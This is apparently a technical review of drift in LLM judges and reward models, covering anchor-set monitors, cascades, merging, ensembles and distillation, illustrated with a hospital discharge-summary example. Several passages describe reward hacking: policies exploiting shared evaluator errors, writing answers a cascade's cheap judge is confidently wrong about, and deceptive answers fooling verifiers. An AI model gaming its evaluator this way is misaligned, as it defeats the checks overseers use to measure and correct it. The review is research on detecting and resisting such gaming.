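At launch, 80% of the summaries are good. The judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so the dashboard shows a 76% acceptance rate. Then a new summarizer is introduced, and only 70% of its summaries are good. Its mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge accepts 43% of the bad summaries. The dashboard still shows 76%, although the judge's agreement with physicians has fallen from 88% to 80%.

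Singh and colleagues measured this kind of response shift in mathematics. They had language models attempt Olympiad-style problems 20 times each. The weaker models, mostly older or smaller, were right about 25% of the time, and the stronger ones about 45%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong solution by the same model. The judge had to pick the right one in both orders to be counted as correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

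The team fine-tuned three base models on about 70,000 pairs from either the weaker or the stronger models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught a judge to imitate explanations by GPT-4o that ended in the right verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to favor such explanations over ones that ended in the wrong verdict. Some judges learned from both methods at once. The two main measures are

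future-proofing = A_strong(J_weak) − A_weak(J_weak)

refresh advantage = A_strong(J_strong) − A_strong(J_weak)

J_weak is a judge trained on the weaker models' solutions, and J_strong is one trained on the stronger models' solutions. A is accuracy, and its subscript gives the source of the test solutions. Future-proofing is negative if a judge does worse on stronger models' outputs than on the kind it was trained on. The refresh advantage is the gain from retraining on up-to-date outputs.

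| Base model and training | J_weak, weak outputs | J_weak, strong outputs | J_strong, strong outputs | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% | −4.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | −5.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% | −4.0 | 2.0 |
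| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | −1.5 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | −3.5 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | −3.2 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | −6.2 | 5.9 |

All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' solutions, and retraining improved all nine, by up to 7.6 points. The paper's text gives that figure for Mistral-24B with DPO, but its detailed results list it under Ministral-8B with both methods. Each test had about 2,500 pairs, so the small gains from SFT alone could be due to chance.

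The negative future-proofing scores are weaker evidence of aging than they seem, because the three base models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the stronger solutions, about as much as the fine-tuned judges did. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to detect. The test problems may also have been harder, because the team kept only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The refresh advantage is more convincing because it compares both judges on the same test. Even the outdated judges stayed 6 to 28 points above their base models on the stronger outputs, so an old specialized judge can still be useful.

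Retrained judges lost little accuracy on old outputs. On the weaker models' solutions, judges trained on stronger models' solutions were about one point less accurate on average than judges trained on weaker models' solutions, with differences ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. A lab can therefore usually replace its judge and rescore last year's outputs with the new one.

Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, which trains an existing judge for one more pass over newer data instead of starting again. They conclude that this gives a better balance between old and new outputs, but the benefit varied. The Llama judge trained with DPO rose from 33.9% to 37.2% on the stronger solutions, about half the gain from full retraining. The Ministral judge stayed at about 54.8%.

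Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrained a reward model during a training run to keep it current. They reused its original comparisons, giving more weight to responses the current policy was likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks without new human labels, but the method requires knowing how probable each response was under the starting model.

The evidence from Singh and colleagues covers only mathematics, where an answer key supplies unlimited free labels. A hospital would need new physician ratings each time it retrained its evaluator. Errors in summaries may also change differently from errors in proofs when a newer model writes them, so the evaluator's loss of accuracy may be larger or smaller than in mathematics.

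### Users ask for new things

A change in requests is easy to miss because it often starts in a small part of the traffic. Suppose psychiatry contributes 10% of the hospital's summaries, and the judge agrees with physicians 65% of the time there and 85% elsewhere. Overall agreement falls by only two points, and the judge's average score may not fall at all.

Singh and colleagues tested a mild version of this change. They tested fine-tuned judges on new solutions to problems in the training data and on solutions to problems left out of it. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. The untuned base models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points, so the unseen problems were not much harder. The fine-tuned judges had apparently learned something about particular problems, perhaps their answers. All the problems came from one collection,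 and a new medical specialty would be a bigger change. A hospital that tests its judge on new summaries of patients already in the training data would overestimate the judge's accuracy on new patients.

Frequent tuning can help a judge keep up, but it can also fit it too closely to recent cases. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PromptOps*, using e-commerce chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judge's model stayed the same, but an optimizer used the human ratings received so far to revise the judge's prompt up to six times during a stream of 500 conversation turns. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low ratings.

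The table shows results for one method, which rewrote the scoring rubric, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge on one of the three stream types. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human rating.

| Part of the stream | Error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.38 | 54% lower |
| Just after the change | 0.67 | 8% higher |
| After the next prompt update | 0.72 | 4% higher |
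| After the last update | 0.48 | 32% lower |

Just before the change, the tuned prompt looked far better than the original, but soon afterward it was slightly worse. A method that chose worked examples for a Gemma judge's prompt was steadier, with an error between 0.53 and 0.57 throughout.

Faster updates also helped: in a variant of the rubric method, updating the prompt whenever the last 20 errors averaged at least 0.4, instead of on a fixed schedule, reduced the error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47. But the optimizer immediately received an accurate human rating for every turn. A lab that labels a few hundred outputs a week would notice the change later and have less data to correct for it. Kleinkop and colleagues also found no method best for both judge models, so a lab would have to compare methods on its own judge.

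### Someone updates the evaluator or its prompt

An update to the judge can shift every score at once, even if the outputs it grades stay the same. Whether the lab notices depends on which statistic it tracks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer model versions.

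| Version change | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

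Correlation stayed level or rose in all five cases, because a shift that affects every essay equally doesn't change it. A lab that tracked only correlation would have approved Sonnet 4.6 as a slight improvement, although the model graded the same essays 133 points lower. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, fell sharply for that update. A shift can also be an improvement, as with Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite, which moved closer to the human scores.

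The average score can also hide the fact that a judge has almost stopped distinguishing between items. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of open models score research proposals. When they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the average score rose by only 0.45 standard deviations, but the new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, while still writing a different and specific explanation for each. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed. A dashboard would have shown a small rise and unusually steady scores. The same update did not cause this collapse when the models reviewed code, so a lab needs to test an update on its own task.

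Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) likewise found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a newer or larger judge is not reliably better. They compared several pairs of judges one step apart in size or version, and only the step from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 4-billion-parameter one gave a robust gain.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 judge calls on frozen items before using it:

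1. If more than half the items get the same score, or the judge barely separates good items from flawed ones, do not use it.
2. If the order of the items changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, rescore everything that matters or keep the old version.
3. If only the average has moved, recalibrate the scores.

The order of these steps matters because recalibration cannot repair the earlier problems. For example, no formula can recover a ranking from 300 nearly identical scores. The thresholds are provisional because the researchers set them after seeing much of their data.

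Staying on one version of the judge postpones the problem if an outside company hosts it. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English experiments. A hospital that relied on a hosted judge in this situation would have to change judges on the provider's schedule.

### People change their standard

People may begin to expect more even if the outputs, requests and judge stay the same. The judge keeps applying the standard in its training labels or rubric, so its scores don't change.

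*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found evidence of rising standards among visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compare answers from two anonymous models. They can choose either answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. The study covered 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

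People who kept voting became stricter, so new visitors alone do not explain the rise. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, type and difficulty of the questions. They did not have the text of the questions, so they could not rule out that other changes in them contributed.

Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes changed little, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because better models arrived while voters became harder to please. A dashboard based on human votes can therefore also look normal while voters' standards change.

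Preferences between answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend. A judge trained to choose between two summaries may therefore stay accurate longer than one trained to decide whether a summary is good enough. The hospital can correct for a changing standard by having people judge the same reference pairs in each period. On Chatbot Arena, subtracting the change on other models' pairs reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points.

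Fitting an evaluator to one round of ratings can also produce an apparent gain that does not last. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Between rounds, they fitted an LLM evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. Each researcher also rated one human-written idea in both rounds without being told it would return.

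The apparent improvement in the AI ideas disappeared after the team subtracted the change in ratings of the repeated idea. But this correction was uncertain because the repeated idea's average gain of 0.44 points, on a scale from 0 to 10, had a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The scientists' standards may not have changed at all. The study is better evidence that a single expert's ratings are noisy than that scientists became more lenient.

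### Anchor sets

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs and their human labels, to tell whether scores fell because the product got worse or because the judge got stricter. The current judge rescores these outputs at regular intervals. The outputs stay the same, so if their scores change by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

Li's method works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each rescored anchor that the judge has become stricter:

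new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(g₀ − g)]

Here g is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and g₀ is its average at the start. The stake λ depends only on earlier results. A second bet in the opposite direction tests whether the judge has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and each has at most a 1% chance of ever growing to 100 times its starting money. Five quality scores and two directions make ten bets, so raising an alarm when any bet reaches that level keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%, no matter how often the lab checks.

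Ordinary statistical tests exceed their stated false alarm rate when a lab repeats them. Li ran a common test with a 5% error rate after every new anchor score, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

A similar monitor watches the scores of live outputs. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of outputs after the live alarm (the guard window), the method blames the judge. Otherwise, it blames the product. Li tested this with 200 anchors, rescoring one for every five live outputs:

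- When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries of Reddit posts. It never blamed the product, but the new judge was more lenient and the live monitor reacts only to falling scores, so this was an easy test.
- When Li told the original judge to grade more strictly, the method wrongly blamed the product in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers with a guard window of 50 outputs, and in 10 with a window of 300. On the Reddit summaries, where the scores fell further, it made no such mistake with the longer window.
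- With only 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 outputs, the monitor detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in just 7% of runs.

In half of the 120 strict-grading runs, the product had also gotten worse. Li counts blaming the judge as correct in those runs, because a changed judge makes the live scores unreliable. The lab would still need to recheck the product after correcting the judge.

Fixed anchors reveal little about the other causes of drift, because the anchors stay the same when new models or new patients arrive.

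| Cause of drift | Rescoring fixed anchors | Fresh human labels on live outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models write the outputs | Misses it | Can detect it |
| Users ask for new things | Misses it | Can detect it if the sample includes enough new requests |
| Someone updates the evaluator | Detects it quickly | Can detect it, but more slowly |
| People change their standard | Misses it unless people relabel the anchors | Can detect it if raters apply the current standard |

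Anchors also give only a rough estimate of a shift's size. Zhang and Yang found that a newer Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on their anchors but 0.11 stricter on a larger pool of proposals. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the pool. Because Li combines anchors from all topics, a change that affects only psychiatric summaries could go unnoticed.

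### A production judge at Netflix

Netflix combined a production judge with weekly human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes short messages that tell members why the service recommends a title, for example because it resembles a film they watched. The system produced hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week during controlled experiments. LLM judges checked each one against three required criteria and sent failures back for revision. The system dropped any that still failed after three retries.

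Each week, the team drew about 300 explanations for human review. The sample included explanations that passed immediately, passed after revision or never passed, and it favored newer titles, where the team expected drift to appear first. Including those that never passed let reviewers find good explanations that the judge had rejected, which nobody would see in the live product.

At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority label served as the reference. The team compared the judge and each rater with this label, and required

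judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation among raters

The "score" is one of several agreement measures, such as the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects. If the judge falls below the minimum on any of them, the system retunes the judge's rubric, and a person reviews the new version before release.

The limit adjusts to difficult weeks, when people also disagree more, but it can become very loose. If three raters score 96%, 92% and 88%, the limit is 84%. If they score 98%, 90% and 82%, it drops to 74%. A standard deviation based on three people is also unreliable, so the limit could move by several points from week to week even if the judge's accuracy stayed the same.

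During the five-week test, the judge never fell below the limit, even on new titles, but human reviewers still found recurring problems. Some explanations of stand-up comedy linked specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing. Measuring agreement on the criteria could not detect problems that the criteria didn't cover. The team's experts then revised the guidelines used for both the human ratings and the judge's rubric, so both changed together.

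Kong and colleagues also treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the generator has got worse. A stricter judge would cause the same fall, so an anchor set would help distinguish the two causes. The system never had to retune the judge during the live test, and the experiments ran for only months, so their account offers little evidence on how well the automatic repair works.

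### What 300 labels a week can show

Suppose the hospital also collects 300 fresh physician labels each week, and its judge normally agrees with 85% of them. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 300) = 0.040

or about 4 points. An unchanged judge could easily score anywhere from 81% to 89% in a given week. If its true agreement fell to 82%, a single week's result would drop below 81% only about 30% of the time. The hospital would probably see a number like 82% or 83% and have no good reason to act on it.

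Pooling weeks reduces the margin, but it halves only when the number of labels quadruples.

| Comparison | 95% margin | Chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 82% |
|---|---|---|
| One week against a well-established 85% | 4.0 points | About 30% |
| Four weeks against a well-established 85% | 2.0 points | About 80% |
| One week against the week before | 5.9 points | About 17% |
| Four weeks against the previous four | 3.0 points | About 50% |

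Pooling delays detection. One week after a 3-point fall, a four-week average has dropped by less than one point. Pooling also mixes departments, so a serious failure in psychiatry can go unnoticed in the total. If the hospital checks the 95% margin every week, it should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the judge hasn't changed.

Rescoring the same items removes much of the noise, because a difficult summary is difficult for both versions of the judge. Suppose an old and a new version both score 300 anchors. The new one gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and 3 right that the old one got wrong. Agreement has fallen by 9 items, or 3 points, and the margin depends mainly on the 15 items that changed:

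1.96 × √(12 + 3 − 9²/300) / 300 = 0.025

A 3-point fall is now larger than the 2.5-point margin. At this rate of changed verdicts, the hospital would detect such a fall about 60% of the time, or nearly 90% with 600 anchors, and could do so on the day of the update. The advantage depends on how often the two versions agree. If 36 verdicts became wrong and 27 became right, the net fall would be the same, but the margin would be 5.2 points.

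Numerical scores can reveal a shift with fewer items than right-or-wrong verdicts can. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions required about 100 essays. This check needs no human labels, but without them it can show only that the scores moved, not whether they moved toward the human standard.

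This rescoring doesn't help if the judge has stayed the same but the summaries or patients have changed. To detect those changes, the hospital needs its weekly labels, with extra ones from new departments and new summarizers. To check the human standard, it can ask physicians to relabel some old anchors without seeing the original labels. This check would need many summaries and several physicians because one person's ratings can vary widely. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a single researcher's rating of the same idea had to move by about 4.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale before the change clearly exceeded that person's normal variation.

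## Which ways of adapting an evaluator cost the least robustness?

Domain prompts, fixed rules and a stronger judge for doubtful cases reduce robustness the least, because they don't change the general model's weights and a lab can undo them. Fine-tuning can bring larger gains, especially for a small model, but it changes how the evaluator behaves in every domain. Mixing general data into the fine-tuning data limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. Resistance to gaming is harder to compare, because several of these methods have only been tested for accuracy.

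### Domain prompts and rubrics

The lightest method is to write the domain's standards into a general model's prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and test the wording on labeled cases. Popov and colleagues found that this made GPT-5.4 about 8 points more accurate at choosing between translations.

A prompt change that helps on one test can lower accuracy on another. When Huang and colleagues tested the early fine-tuned judges, they also varied the prompts of general models. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason before its verdict raised its accuracy on PandaLM's test from 64.4% to 70.0%. Adding examples to the prompt helped about as much on that test but lowered accuracy on JudgeLM's test from 72.6% to 69.4%.

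A prompt has no effect outside its domain as long as it is used only there. If a cardiology prompt works badly for psychiatry, a hospital can write a second prompt for the same model.

In law, adding legal knowledge and reasoning to a general model currently looks better than using a specialized reward model. *LegalRewardBench* (October 2026), a human-verified benchmark, recommends this approach because strong general models were the most robust evaluators of legal answers, while existing fine-tuned reward models transferred less reliably. However, the benchmark mainly covers Chinese law, and the paper does not report complete results for a reward model trained on legal data.

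Rubrics can also guide training. *LexReward* (2026) compared a reward built from a detailed legal rubric with one that checked only the final answer, such as the predicted charge or statute. Training on the final answer improved little beyond that answer, and the quality of the legal basis stagnated or declined. Training on the rubric reward improved the reasoning as well as the answer. But the quality measures came from the same criteria as the reward, so metric interference may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

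### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A cascade lets a cheap or specialized judge decide the easy cases and sends the rest to a stronger one. Huang and colleagues built one called CascadedEval around their fine-tuned judges:

1. The fine-tuned judge gives its verdict, and the lab measures how uncertain the judge was about each token it wrote.
2. The lab subtracts the uncertainty of the original model, before fine-tuning, on the same text.
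3. GPT-4 judges the less confident half of the cases again, and its verdict replaces the first one.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is 0.06 if the judge gives "A" 99% and "B" 1%, and 0.67 if it gives them 60% and 40%.

The cascades that started with JudgeLM and Auto-J averaged 77.5% and 77.2% over four tests, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone, and used half as many GPT-4 calls. But even sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would close about half the gap between the first judge and GPT-4. The table shows how much of that gap each cascade closed on data from outside the first judge's own test set.

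| First judge and test | First judge alone | Cascade | GPT-4 alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, safety | 82.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 85% |
| JudgeLM, PandaLM test | 68.2% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 91% |
| JudgeLM, Auto-J test | 45.3% | 54.1% | 56.9% | 76% |
| Auto-J, safety | 72.8% | 93.9% | 98.8% | 81% |
| Auto-J, PandaLM test | 72.2% | 76.3% | 75.8% | 114% |
| Auto-J, JudgeLM test | 77.8% | 81.1% | 84.2% | 51% |

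Confidence was useful in five of the six cases. In the other, the cascade did no better than random selection. Auto-J was right on 80.2% of the half it kept, so GPT-4 must have been right on about 82.0% of the half it received, less than its 84.2% on the whole test. The examples that were hard for Auto-J were also harder for GPT-4.

Cheap and expensive judges may often err on the same items, which would limit what any cascade can correct. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites evidence of these shared errors.

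*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence on unfamiliar work more directly. It used a cascade that started with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 held-out pairs, the cascade sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price.

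The team then tried two new workloads on which JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, using 100 local labels from each to set the confidence threshold. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only about a quarter of the cost. This is a good way for a cascade to fail, because the lab spends more before its evaluations become less accurate.

Confidence was a weaker sign of a correct verdict when the wrong answer was better written. The probability that an error had lower confidence than a correct verdict was 0.84 for ordinary pairs and 0.76 when the style favored the wrong answer. On free prose without a reference text, every LLM judge in the study had close to chance accuracy but was still confident.

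The threshold can also stop working in a new domain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), tested methods for correcting a judge's stated confidence on eight tasks, including mathematics, code and summarization. One of them, temperature scaling, uses a single number T:

corrected confidence = σ(log[s / (1 − s)] / T)

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the judge's original confidence by a constant T. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. A correction fitted on one task by a related method did harm in 34% of transfers to another task, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task.

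Temperature scaling doesn't change how a judge ranks cases by confidence. It helps a lab that escalates everything below 80% confidence, but makes no difference to one that always escalates the least confident half. It also won't help if the judge is most confident about its mistakes.

Neither cascade study trained a policy against its cascade. A policy trained that way could learn to write answers that the first judge is confidently wrong about, because those never reach the stronger judge. Sending the stronger judge a random sample of cases where the first judge is confident would at least reveal such answers.

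### Fine-tuning on mixed data

A lab can fine-tune an evaluator without losing general skill by training on a mix of its own labels and general ones. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami's models lost general accuracy only in the last stage of training, which used in-domain examples alone.

Mixing does not always work that well, because examples from different domains can push the same weights in opposite directions. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, describe the effect of one small training step. With two domains, general (G) and medical (M), the change in the general loss is approximately

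change = −η × (λ_G |g_G|² + λ_M g_G · g_M)

Here η is the step size, λ is each domain's share of the training, and g is each domain's gradient, which determines how strongly and in which direction training on that domain changes the weights. The last term is negative if the two domains change the weights in opposing directions.

Suppose |g_G|² is 1 and g_G · g_M is −0.5. If the training data is half general and half medical, general progress is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, half of what it would be without the conflict. If 80% of the data is medical, general progress is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the evaluator gets worse at general tasks. General data would need to make up at least a third of the mixture to prevent this. A lab does not know these numbers in advance, and they change during training, so it has to try several mixtures and test each one on general data.

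Su and colleagues measured the conflict by training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as a judge, adding one domain at a time. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The table shows the judge's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
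| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on mathematics also improved the judge on code, a related subject, but made it worse on safety. Adding safety data more than reversed that decline, but reduced accuracy in mathematics somewhat. Mixing training data worked less well with a Qwen model of the same size. On JudgeBench, the judge trained on mixed data scored 57.8%, about the same as the untrained model, while separate specialists averaged 69.7% on their own domains.

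General data does not guarantee resistance to gaming either, because a policy may find mistakes that the data doesn't contain.

### Merging with a domain model

Merging gives a reward model domain knowledge without new preference labels. The general reward model and the mathematics or code model that Lin and colleagues averaged in DogeRM had to come from the same base model, so that each weight in one corresponded to a weight in the other:

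merged weight = λ × domain model's weight + (1 − λ) × reward model's weight

The main experiments used λ = 0.35. The merged model kept the reward model's final layer, which produces the score. Choosing λ requires a small set of labeled comparisons, so Lin and colleagues also tested fine-tuning the reward model on such a set instead.

| Test | Reward model | Fine-tuned on a small mathematics set | Merged with a mathematics model |
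|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics pairs | 68.2% | 68.7% | 85.2% |
| Code pairs | 78.9% | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Difficult chat pairs | 47.6% | 48.5% | 44.7% |
| Safety pairs | 44.6% | 44.4% | 43.8% |
| School mathematics, best of 16 answers | 35.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% |

Merging was clearly the better use of a small labeled set. The merged model's losses on chat and safety look minor, but the original reward model already scored below 50% on both, no better than guessing, so the test can't show how much a competent evaluator would lose.

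Merging also helps less in practice than the gain on pairs suggests. It raised the accuracy of a Mistral-based reward model on pairs of mathematics answers from 55% to 85%, but when that model chose the best of 16 answers, the share of correct answers rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%.

DogeRM (2024) covered only mathematics and code. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) applied merging to models that evaluate answers about images. It used 400 comparisons to choose the settings, which suggests that merging with "no new labels" still requires a few hundred in practice.

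Lin and colleagues did not train a policy against their merged models. In the verifier study, mathematical models were vulnerable to deceptive answers. Merging could introduce the same weakness, so a lab should test for it before using a merged evaluator in training.

### Ensembles

A lab can also combine evaluators by averaging their scores. This keeps the general evaluator intact, but it multiplies the cost of each judgment and helps only if the evaluators make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), expresses this as an effective number of evaluators:

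effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1) × ρ]

If the errors of the evaluators in an ensemble have an average correlation of 0.5, five evaluators reduce error as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and 20 as much as 1.9. No ensemble with that correlation can reduce error more than two independent evaluators would. A hospital would gain more from adding one evaluator trained on different data than from adding ten more copies trained on the same physicians' ratings.

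Disagreement within an ensemble can expose errors that its members don't share. But Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the evaluators' scores alone can reveal a shared error, and that a lab needs an outside standard to find one. A single stronger judge is a flawed standard, because its random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. With two unrelated checks, such as an exact rule and a judge from another model family, a lab can tell these errors apart.

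Experiments support the same conclusion. According to Afrin and Shihab's review, ensembles often reduce overoptimization, but the errors their members share remain exploitable. Ensembles work better if their members already differed before they were fine-tuned as reward models.

Some versions need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which researchers trained several small adapters on one base model, and these resisted reward hacking better than several scoring layers on a shared model. Other researchers averaged the weights of reward models trained under different conditions. The averaged model was more reliable on unfamiliar inputs and took no more compute to run than a single model. Unlike DogeRM, this method averages models that have all learned to evaluate.

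### Distilling specialists into one evaluator

Su and colleagues proposed a heavier remedy for the conflict between domains. Their method, RM-OPD, first trains a separate specialist for each domain and then teaches a single student model to judge like all of them:

1. Reinforcement learning turns copies of one base model into specialists in mathematics, code and safety.
2. The student, another copy, writes its own judgment of a pair of answers.
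3. The specialist for that domain gives a probability for every token the student wrote.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave a lower one.

The training signal for each token is

signal = log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the specialist assigns a token a probability of 40% and the student assigned it 20%, the signal for that token is +0.69. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final verdict, so a poor explanation that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one. The specialist's probabilities give feedback on the whole explanation.

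The researchers also had to balance the domains' influence. Mathematical judgments were so long that they made up 63% of the tokens, while safety judgments made up only 15%. Without a correction, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and hardly changed on mathematics. A lab that mixes equal numbers of medical and general examples could have the same problem if the judgments for one kind are much longer.

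With the DeepSeek model, the student averaged 79.5% over 12 tests in the three domains. The specialists averaged 79.1% on their own domains, and the untrained model averaged 65.5%. On JudgeBench, the student scored 73.1%, the model trained on mixed data 69.0%, and the specialists 75.4%.

Outside the three domains, the results were less consistent.

| Test outside the training domains | Untrained | Mixed training | RM-OPD |
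|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 59.4% | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| Creative writing, best of several | – | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Professional content, best of several | – | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| Creative writing, pairs | – | 67.7% | 65.0% |

On chat, RM-OPD scored 1.6 points above the untrained model, while mixed training scored 1.3 below it. On creative writing, RM-OPD beat mixed training when the judge had to pick the best of several texts, but did worse when there were only two.

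This method needs far more data and hardware than most narrow deployments have. Su and colleagues used about 74,000 labeled pairs and 16 high-end graphics processors. A hospital might simplify it by training one specialist model on medical cases and using the original general model as the second teacher. The student would then learn from the specialist on medical cases and stay close to its old behavior elsewhere. Su and colleagues did not test this. They also did not train a policy against the distilled evaluator, so its better accuracy is little evidence of whether a policy would learn to game it.

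### Combining rules with a model

A program can check some requirements without learned judgment. In their study of verifiers, Huang and colleagues found that when rule-based checks accepted an answer in mathematics, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checks rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more than 40% on a general science dataset.

Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers recovers some of them. If the rules find a share r of the correct answers and the model finds a share m of those left over,

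share found by both = r + (1 − r) × m

With r = 0.86 and m = 0.5, the combination finds 93% of correct answers. In training, the untuned model added 2.3 points to the policy's mathematics score, but training took about 26% longer. On general science, where the rules missed more, the combination added 3.6 points.

Adding the model to the rules creates nearly all the risk that a policy will get undeserved reward, as happened with the fine-tuned verifier. Huang and colleagues advise using rules alone where the rules recognize nearly all the correct answers, and otherwise choosing a model that gives a verdict without written reasoning, such as xVerify.

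A discharge summary can be written correctly in many ways, so a rule can't establish that one is acceptable. Rules can still reject a summary, for example if it contains a dose that appears nowhere in the patient's record or leaves out a listed allergy. The language identifier that Zouhar and colleagues recommend for COMET works the same way. The policy can't earn reward for a violation that a rule detects, however persuasive its text is, but it can still exploit the learned evaluator's errors on anything the rules don't check.

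### Reweighting old labels during training

The methods so far change the evaluator before training starts. Ackermann and colleagues update it during training by reweighting its old comparisons. In theory, the weight of each one is

w = [π_now(preferred) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(preferred) × π_start(rejected)]

Here π_now and π_start are the probabilities of a response under the current and starting policies. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to write the preferred summary and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 6.

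For whole texts, these ratios can become so large that a few comparisons would dominate the training. The researchers therefore raised each weight to the power of 0.001. A comparison that had become a million times more likely got a weight of only 1.014, so the reward model still learned from nearly the same mixture as before.

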